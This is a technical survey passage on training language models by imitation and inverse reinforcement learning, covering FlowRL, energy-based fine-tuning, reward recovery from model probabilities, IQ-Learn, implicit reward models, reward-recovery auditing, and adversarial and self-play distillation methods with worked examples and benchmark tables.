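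Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance. On many targets, training with Jensen–Shannon brought the model closer to the target than training with forward KL did, even when they measured closeness by forward KL. The differences between divergences persisted as model size increased from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

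### FlowRL

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for correct answers, which can narrow them to a few ways of solving a problem. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to preserve more of these ways by training the model to match a target distribution. The target is again a reference model tilted by reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}/Z(x)$, but $\beta$ now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it.

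A small network learns to predict $\log Z(x)$ from the prompt. Training samples responses from the policy and minimises

$$\left(\log Z(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\,\hat r(x,y)\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\hat r$ is the reward normalised within a group of responses, as in GRPO. An importance weight corrects for responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote.

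Without the factor $1/|y|$, driving this loss to zero would give the tilted distribution exactly. Zhu and colleagues added the factor because log-probabilities summed over as many as 8,000 tokens made training unstable, but it also changes the target. Setting the loss to zero now gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(|y|\left(\beta\,\hat r(x,y) - \log Z(x)\right)\Big)$$

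For two responses of equal length, FlowRL's exact target multiplies the difference in reward by the number of tokens. With $\beta = 15$, the lower-scoring response gets almost no probability, while correct responses of the same length keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The target is therefore close to the reference model restricted to correct answers, and it still includes many ways of reaching those answers.

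The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over 16 attempts at each problem. The mathematics figures cover six benchmarks. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to estimate advantages.

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
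| LiveCodeBench, 7 billion parameters | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |

FlowRL didn't get the best score on every benchmark. For example, PPO did better on the 2024 AIME competition with the larger model. Removing FlowRL's importance weights lowered the smaller model's average mathematics score from 35.6% to 26.7%.

A language model that judged how varied the solutions were gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. FlowRL also solved 56.3% of LiveCodeBench problems within 16 attempts, compared with 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO, so at least some of the variety was useful.

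### Energy-based fine-tuning

Designers can name a property such as hedging, but they can't list everything that makes a program or a translation good. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) take features from inside the language model and use the features' averages over demonstrated text as targets. They call the method *energy-based fine-tuning* (EBFT).

Before training, they make a frozen copy of the model. The copy reads a prompt and a completion, and the method records its internal activations at the last token, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth. It scales each of the three lists of numbers to length 1 and joins them into one feature vector, $\phi(x,y)$. The loss compares the policy's average features with the demonstrator's, separately for each prompt:

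$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[\phi(x,y)]\,\Big\|^2$$

This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with thousands of learned features and separate targets for each prompt. Most prompts have only one demonstrated completion, so its features substitute for the demonstrator's average. This substitution adds a constant to the expected loss and doesn't change its gradient.

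The gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy writes $n$ completions, and completion $j$ earns the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(x,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(x,y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(x,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(x,\hat y_k)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other completions. The method doesn't need a discriminator because it calculates both terms directly from fixed features.

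In the two-token example, each of the four responses can have its own feature. If the demonstration is aa and the policy generates aa, aa, bb and ba, each aa earns 2 − 2/3 = 1.33 and the other two responses earn nothing. If the policy had generated aa four times, every reward would be zero. Averaged over many demonstrations and samples, a response's reward is twice the difference between its probability under the demonstrator and its probability under the policy. For a uniform policy, this gives 0.40 for aa, −0.20 for ab, −0.30 for ba and 0.10 for bb. These rewards have the same signs as the best discriminator's log-odds. Like the log-odds, they become zero once the policy matches the demonstrator, so training leaves no lasting reward.

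The experiments modify this reward by *whitening* the features, which rescales them so that a few strong directions don't dominate. They estimate the scale from only four completions per prompt. Jelassi and colleagues show that with so few samples, the whitened features of different completions have zero similarity, so the second term penalises only exact repeats. The modified method no longer minimises one fixed loss. Some runs also add a small amount of the ordinary SFT loss.

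The policy generates completions of only eight tokens (four for translation), starting from many points in the same text at once, to save time. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that adding a KL penalty to the feature-matching loss would make the optimum an exponentially tilted version of the original model. The tilt depends on a weighted sum of features, with separate weights for each prompt, and the "energy" in the method's name is the negative of that sum. The experiments used no KL penalty, so this result helps to interpret the method but doesn't describe the trained models.

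### Experiments with energy-based fine-tuning

The main coding experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100,000 programming questions with solutions. Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing unit tests. The table shows each method's best results across three coding benchmarks. Cross-entropy is the SFT loss on held-out solutions. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

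| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Cross-entropy | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT matched reinforcement learning without running any tests on the programs, and it stayed closer to the demonstrated solutions. But the reinforcement learning maximised reward with no KL penalty, and adding one might have prevented much of the increase in its cross-entropy.

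EBFT achieved a lower cross-entropy than SFT, which is surprising because SFT trains directly on cross-entropy. EBFT reached about 0.25 even without any SFT loss. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to whitening, which makes the loss approximate a divergence that behaves like KL when the two distributions are close. When they trained on 40,000 samples of raw Python code, the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy, but EBFT still solved more problems in one attempt (54.8%, against 50.4% for SFT). They couldn't include reinforcement learning in this comparison because raw code comes with no tests.

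In translation, EBFT scored 0.725 on COMET, a learned measure of quality, compared with 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for reinforcement learning. Starting from a model that had already received some SFT raised reinforcement learning to 0.724 and EBFT to 0.734. In that setting, reinforcement learning did better on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and was its training reward.

Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger frozen model did not improve it. Pretraining therefore seems to explain only part of the gain. Removing whitening reduced performance more. When the researchers weakened or removed the penalty on similar completions and left out the SFT loss, cross-entropy rose during training.

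The gains held for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the largest tested. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved on the HumanEval coding benchmark rose from about 55% to 69%. But EBFT required far more computing than SFT, which scored lower. One pass through the programming questions took about 36 hours with EBFT, compared with half an hour on a single GPU with SFT.

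## Recovering a reward from a language model's probabilities

Energy-based fine-tuning takes its reward from a language model's internal activations, and that reward disappears once the policy matches the demonstrator. A model's output probabilities can supply a reward that lasts. Someone watching a robot has to estimate its policy from a limited number of trajectories, but anyone who can run a language model can compute the probability it gives to any response. If the model is the optimum for some reward under a KL penalty, we can solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for that reward:

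$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the *log-ratio reward*, and the second is the same for every response to a prompt. In the two-token example, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the log-ratios are 0.59 for aa, −0.51 for ab, −0.92 for ba and 0.18 for bb. These match the best discriminator's scores against the uniform policy, but computing them doesn't require training a discriminator.

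The same calculation for a single token gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Appending a token leads to only one next state $s'$, so the formula needs no average over outcomes. When we sum the formula over the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel, as shaping terms do, and the final value is zero. This leaves the return of the response minus $V(x)$, the value of the prompt. The probabilities therefore determine each response's return up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, but not the reward of each token.

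### What the log-ratio leaves open

Rewards A and B, which divide the same totals differently between the two tokens, show how much freedom remains within a response.

The unknown constant also prevents comparisons across prompts. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the policy, so a log-ratio of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first response is better.

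A language model gives every response some probability, so even a response that never appeared in training has a log-ratio, which depends on how the model generalises. For the earlier sample of 20 demonstrations without ba, the log-ratio of ba is −1.71 under the two-feature fit but tends to minus infinity when each response has its own reward.

The choice of reference policy can reverse a ranking. Under the uniform reference, bb scores higher than ab. Under the reference from the first section that opens with b 80% of the time, ab scores 0.41 and bb scores −0.29, because bb was already common before training. Someone with only the final model may not know the reference policy or $\beta$.

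With $\beta$ and the reference policy fixed, the log-ratio adds no information to the two models' probabilities. Training on it again reproduces the model. It is useful for optimising more strongly than the original training did, or for fitting a simpler function that extends to other text. Both uses rely on assumptions that we can't confirm from the probabilities.

### Inverse soft-Q learning

*Inverse soft-Q learning*, or IQ-Learn, avoids alternating between a reward and a policy by learning one function, $Q$. The policy $\pi$ and the value $V$ follow from it by the maximum-causal-entropy formulas, and so does the reward:

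$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

A language model produces a number, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. It converts the logits into probabilities in the same way that $Q$ gives $\pi$, by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. IQ-Learn treats the logits as $Q$.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the method as SFT with an extra penalty. Training minimises

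$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the reward that the logits imply, so the squared term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large rewards on demonstrated tokens. SFT alone does not determine these rewards. Adding 5 to every logit in a state changes no probability, but it raises the next token's implied reward by 5 and, without discounting, lowers the previous token's by 5.

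The penalty also changes the policy. In the two-token example without discounting, only the uniform policy can make every implied reward zero. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 therefore lowers the chance of repeating the first token from 75% to about 71.5%, and the chance of opening with the token a from 60% to about 59%. The policy matches the demonstrator less closely, but its output is slightly more varied.

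Wulfmeier and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with SFT on T5 and PaLM 2 models for summarisation, translation and school mathematics. On T5, IQ-Learn performed slightly better than SFT, most clearly in mathematics, and showed larger gains in variety, measured by how much a model's outputs overlapped with one another. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT gave a worse trade-off between performance and variety than IQ-Learn did. On English-to-German translation with PaLM 2, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, while IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on $\lambda$. For the largest T5 model, each update took 1.36 seconds with IQ-Learn and 1.03 seconds with SFT.

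These results used only the demonstrations. Adding the model's own samples made its output more varied but barely improved accuracy. A small artificial task suggests that this is because a language model can't delete a token it has written. In that task, practice raised an agent's success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return to its path after a slip, but made much less difference when it couldn't.

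Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the implied rewards measure quality. They added up the rewards over each sampled response and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and a standard score for the task, such as ROUGE-1, which measures the words that a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Task and score | IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
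| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The IQ-Learn figures come from the version that includes the model's own samples. This helps it distinguish those samples from demonstrations, much as a discriminator does. The test also pools responses to different prompts. SFT leaves the constant for each prompt arbitrary, so variation in these constants could hide a correlation among responses to the same prompt.

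### Training again on the recovered reward

When $\lambda = 0$, the IQ-Learn objective is the SFT loss. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence for text when rewards are not discounted, and conclude that SFT learns a reward for each token as well as a policy. They then use this reward to improve the SFT model.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model rewarded with them directly can raise its score by writing less. Li, Vu and colleagues instead reward each token with

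$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{half}}$ is the same model halfway through SFT. The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. In one worked solution to a wage problem, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the other tokens' rewards changed little.

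They trained four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the final models' responses with those of the SFT models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the final models won on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Ties count as half a win, so a score of 50 means no improvement over SFT.

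| Model | Reward for each token | Same total, given at the end | Without the half-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The first two versions give each response the same total reward. In theory they also update the policy in the same direction on average, because later tokens can't affect rewards already received. The large difference for Mistral therefore probably comes from training noise. How a reward divides credit among tokens can matter in practice even when it doesn't change the optimum.

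Like training on plain log-probabilities, training on this reward can overshoot the demonstrator. Suppose that in the two-token example $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ matches the demonstrator and $\pi_{\mathrm{half}}$ is halfway between the demonstrator and the uniform policy. Training on the reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ moves the policy further in the direction that SFT was moving, so it answers aa 54% of the time instead of 45%, and ba 5% instead of 10%.

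Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that a gain of $m$ in the recovered return guarantees a gain of at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$ in the true return, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's reward. For a response of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the recovered return must rise by more than 10 to guarantee any gain in the true return. The demonstrations don't determine the true token rewards, so nobody can check $\varepsilon$ from them.

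*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a reward from a single model, without a baseline. It also treats the logits as $Q$, so the return of a whole response is $\alpha\log\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. For a given prompt, this return ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them.

Such a ranking is sensible if the demonstrator writes better responses more often, but wording can distort it. Suppose a correct answer has ten wordings, each with a probability of 6%, and a wrong answer has one wording with a probability of 20%. The model gives the correct answer three times as often as the wrong one, but the wrong answer gets a higher reward than any wording of the correct one.

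Li, Xu and colleagues point out that the same formula covers another way to score answers. We can show a model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward measures the model's judgement of the answer, which can differ from how often the model would write it.

Since the true reward isn't identifiable, the bound covers only the error in comparing two responses to the same prompt. If the model's log-probability for every token is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, the predicted probability that one response beats the other is wrong by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is uninformative from 200 tokens onward, because it reaches 1, the largest error a probability can have.

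In experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues, this reward outperformed prompting a language model to act as a judge, and it could outperform reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward gives a bound on the model's shortfall that grows with $H$ rather than $H^2$. The $H^2$ bound comes from the older analysis of behaviour cloning, which Foster and colleagues improved on, so the proof doesn't establish that imitation alone must do worse on long responses.

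### Why a language model can be a poor reward model

People often express preferences by choosing between two responses. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that response $y^+$ beats $y^-$ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

The constant for the prompt cancels in the difference, so this formula depends only on the log-ratio. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) substitutes the log-ratio for $r$ and trains the language model on the comparisons. The trained model can then serve as an *implicit reward model* for scoring responses. An *explicit reward model* starts from the same language model but adds a linear layer that converts its internal representation of the whole response into a score.

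In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models with the same data, loss and starting models. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both kinds learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

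A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the internal representations are fixed and the model is trained to score the one-word answer "Yes" above "No". The difference between their log-probabilities depends only on the output weights for those two words, so training changes only those weights. The log-ratios of "Sure" and "Nope" remain equal, so the implicit model can rank them no better than chance. The explicit model learns which representations should score highly, so it can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes".

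On longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of other tokens that would fit in the same place, often the ones a paraphrase would use.

Razin and colleagues then tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly. The rewording rows use familiar content in a different form, such as paraphrases and translations for the chat-trained models.

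| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did better when they were moved from chat to mathematics and code, so they aren't always worse. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage.

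An earlier explanation for why implicit models are weak was that they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, the researchers used the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route. Recognising a correct route requires only a change in its probability relative to the reference policy. Raising that probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion gives the route a log-ratio of 2.3, although the model will still almost never write it.

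These models learned from comparisons, so the experiments don't directly test rewards taken from an SFT model. But they show that rewards with equivalent formulas can behave differently on new text, because the network generalises differently in each case.

### Reading a training objective from outputs

Some researchers want to recover a reward to find out what a model's developers trained it to do. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which objective the method should recover.

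Each training pair consisted of a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic output from the original model, before that training. A linear layer on the original model's internal representation learned to score the non-toxic output higher. The loss penalised wrongly ordered pairs twice as steeply as it rewarded correctly ordered ones.

The researchers summarise the result as up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. The detailed figures, 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, measure how well the reward separates toxic sentences from non-toxic ones. This is a narrower task than predicting which of two responses people would prefer.

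Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. Toxic output from the smaller model fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%, but the original training had hardly changed that model. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified sentences no better than chance, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%.

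The experiment shows that training against toxicity left a signal that a linear function could detect. It doesn't show that the method would discover an unknown objective, because the researchers chose the data and the pairs with toxicity in mind. The method also didn't identify a unique reward. Eight of the rewards it produced in one run classified sentences about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic text or rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this range useful because a developer could choose among the rewards, but an auditor couldn't tell which one shaped the model.

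*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from members of the same group, addresses this ambiguity with a Bayesian method. The method starts with a probability distribution over linear rewards and updates it using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each comparison treats a response from the trained model as preferred to one from the original model. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, the reward that best fits these comparisons is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. An auditor with access to those probabilities could compute the ratio directly, so the method's main contributions are a simpler reward function and an estimate of its uncertainty.

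For models trained against toxicity, the recovered reward correctly identified the trained model's response in 75% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 77% at 8 billion. For models trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% at both sizes. Perfect accuracy may be impossible in this test because the two models sometimes produce similar text.

Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The distribution over rewards became much narrower than after a single round, while accuracy on pairs stayed about the same (75.2%, against 76.0%). They interpret the narrowing as progress on identifiability, but exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrives all at once or in parts, so dividing the data can't add information. The distribution also covers only linear functions of the chosen features, and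 it can narrow around a wrong reward if the true reward isn't one of those functions.

Training on the recovered rewards gave stronger evidence. With the reward from the first round, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. These later rewards were good enough to reproduce the change in behaviour, though other rewards might have done the same.

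The uncertainty estimate also helped detect unusual inputs. After the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, a randomly chosen altered case had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal one 86% to 88% of the time. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. For a linear reward, though, the uncertainty is a weighted sum of squared features, so it tends to rise for any text with extreme feature values. An auditor can use it as a warning that the recovered reward is unreliable on an input, but not to learn what the model was trained to do there.

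Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that a classifier served as the true objective. Their method also requires outputs from the model as it was before the audited training, which outsiders often can't obtain. Using a different model as the baseline would mix the effects of that training with every other difference between the two models.

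## Training language models to be indistinguishable from demonstrations

A mismatched baseline also causes problems for discriminators. Suppose GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and the model in training is the much older GPT-2. A discriminator that compares their responses might learn what makes an answer helpful, but it could separate them just as well by formatting or by the verbs GPT-4 uses most often. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn in *InverseRLignment* that such a discriminator mostly learns to identify a text's source, which is a poor guide to its quality.

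### Comparing a model with its earlier self

To avoid the cost and instability of adversarial training, Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator once and used it only to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model. Those candidates all come from the same model, so a score that detects GPT-4's habits does little to rank them. They considered three ways to choose the discriminator's training data:

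- Demonstrations against the initial model's responses. These differ in both quality and origin.
- Demonstrations against the SFT model's responses. The gap in quality is smaller here, so origin explains more of the difference.
- The SFT model's responses against the initial model's. Both come from the same network before and after fine-tuning, so the difference mostly reflects what fine-tuning taught.

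The third choice worked best in tests with GPT-2 on harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the selected responses better than the SFT model's in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and worse in 18%. For helpfulness, the figures were 93% and 3%. Selection with a reward model trained on preference data did worse on harmlessness and slightly better on helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

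For the third choice, the density-ratio formula implies that the optimal discriminator would output the log-ratio of the SFT model's probability to the initial model's. This ratio can be computed directly from the two models, so training a discriminator changes only how the score generalises.

Selecting by this score also moves the output away from the demonstrations. In the two-token example, suppose the initial model is uniform and the SFT model matches the demonstrator. The highest-scoring of four responses is then aa 91% of the time, although the demonstrator answers aa only 45% of the time. The method recovers a reward, which Sun and van der Schaar use only to select responses, not to train a model.

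### Learning from a teacher's text alone

Training a student model to match a demonstrator, or teacher, requires feedback on the student's current responses. On-policy distillation gets this feedback from the teacher's token probabilities, but developers of commercial models often release only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that in this case the feedback must come from the teacher's text and must evaluate the current student's own responses.

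*Generative adversarial distillation* (GAD) meets both with a discriminator that changes along with the student. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, start the discriminator as a copy of the student and add a layer that turns its representation of the last token into a score, $D(x,y)$. For each prompt, the discriminator compares the teacher's response $y_T$ with a student's response $y_S$ and minimises

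$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from preference learning, except that the teacher's response always counts as the preferred one, so no person or model judges which response is better.

Training begins with a warm-up. The student goes through the teacher's responses once by SFT, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Two passes of adversarial training follow, each repeating these steps:

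1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones, with a small KL penalty.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs of the teacher's response and each of the student's.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score is again the log density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score.

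Ye and colleagues collected about 200,000 responses from GPT-5 Chat and trained five smaller models on them. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with its own. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two equally, and the teacher, GPT-5 Chat, scored 51.7. The table's last column shows SODA, a method described below that uses less compute.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
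| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Human judges also preferred GAD. It won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing with SFT or the original model. On three sets of prompts from other sources, SFT helped little and sometimes lowered the score, while GAD still improved it.

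These results show that GAD's answers are better, but not that they are harder to distinguish from the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 that a student matching GPT-5 Chat perfectly would score. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, and its answers were closer in length to the teacher's. Ye and colleagues conclude that SFT copies local phrasing while GAD captures the teacher's overall style, but they don't measure overall style separately.

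Part of the difference may come from the direction in which each method measures the mismatch between the teacher's and student's distributions. In a small simulation, the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could match.

The method depends on keeping the two models evenly matched. For the 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, because the discriminator could tell the responses apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, no better than SFT. A discriminator twice the student's size didn't help. With a frozen discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to raise the score the discriminator gave it by writing excessively long responses.

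GAD is also useful when the teacher's probabilities are available but the two models split text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared directly. GAD beat SFT in seven of eight comparisons with Qwen2.5 14B as the teacher and two Llama models as students.

### One snapshot of the student

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, ask whether the discriminator has to follow the student at all. Their method does without one:

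1. Before any training, the student writes one response to every prompt.
2. The student trains briefly on the teacher's responses by SFT.
3. DPO trains it to prefer the teacher's response to its own original one.

SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and scored 0.9 points higher on average. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper. SODA trained the 7-billion-parameter student in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD on the same hardware, and used 27% less memory per processor.

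The rejected responses need to be the student's own. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, using another model's responses lowered the score from 49.2 to 48.0, and deliberately poor ones from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. Chen and colleagues explain that the student learns little from training against mistakes it would never make.

SODA doesn't generally aim at the teacher's distribution, though. With unlimited data, the best DPO score for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability $\pi_T$ divided by the original student's, $\pi_0$. If the warmed-up student is $\pi_w$, the final policy is therefore proportional to

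$$\pi_w(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and no warm-up, this is exactly the teacher's distribution. But the warm-up has already moved the student towards the teacher, and DPO then adds the full correction again. In the two-token example, a uniform student whose warm-up matched the demonstrator would end up answering aa 62% of the time instead of 45%. This overshooting could help explain how the largest Llama student outscored its teacher on all four test sets.

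The same Qwen student scored 47.8 instead of 49.2 when the researchers replaced the rejected responses with newly sampled ones after 200 training steps. By then the student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so it learned less from the comparisons. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem with students of around 72 billion parameters or more, which may rival the teacher from the start.

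### Self-play as adversarial imitation

*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN) repeats a similar comparison in rounds. In each round, a snapshot of the model, $\pi_k$, responds to the prompts. Training then raises the score of the demonstrations relative to the snapshot's responses, where the score is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}$$

The resulting model becomes the next snapshot. This procedure has no separate discriminator, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that it is still adversarial imitation.

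SPIN's score can be derived from the usual adversarial game between a reward and a policy. If a KL penalty ties each policy update to the last snapshot $\pi_k$, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_k e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives SPIN's score, up to a constant for each prompt. Because the reward can be written in terms of the policy it would produce, the language model serves as its own discriminator, and fitting the reward to the data also yields the policy.

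In SPIN, the reference policy also writes the rejected responses. If each round has unlimited data and trains to the optimum, the next policy is proportional to

$$\pi_k(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator. Starting from a uniform policy in the two-token example, $\beta = 1$ reaches the demonstrator in one round. With $\beta = 2$, the share of aa rises from 25% to 35%, then 40%, and approaches 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it jumps to 62%, returns to 25% in the next round, and keeps alternating. Smaller values make the swings grow. Once the policy does match, the demonstrator's responses and its own have the same distribution, so nothing pushes it further.

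Li and colleagues prove that the game approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, using a $\beta$ that grows with $K$. The proof assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator. It applies only to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas in practice people use the last policy.

The analysis also suggested a change. SPIN's score has no upper or lower limit, so a response that the demonstrator never gives can drive it towards minus infinity. Adding a penalty on squared rewards, averaged equally over demonstrations and the policy's responses, changes the best reward to

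$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty. This always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In practice, the modified method trains the log-ratio towards the upper limit on demonstrations and towards the lower limit on the snapshot's responses.

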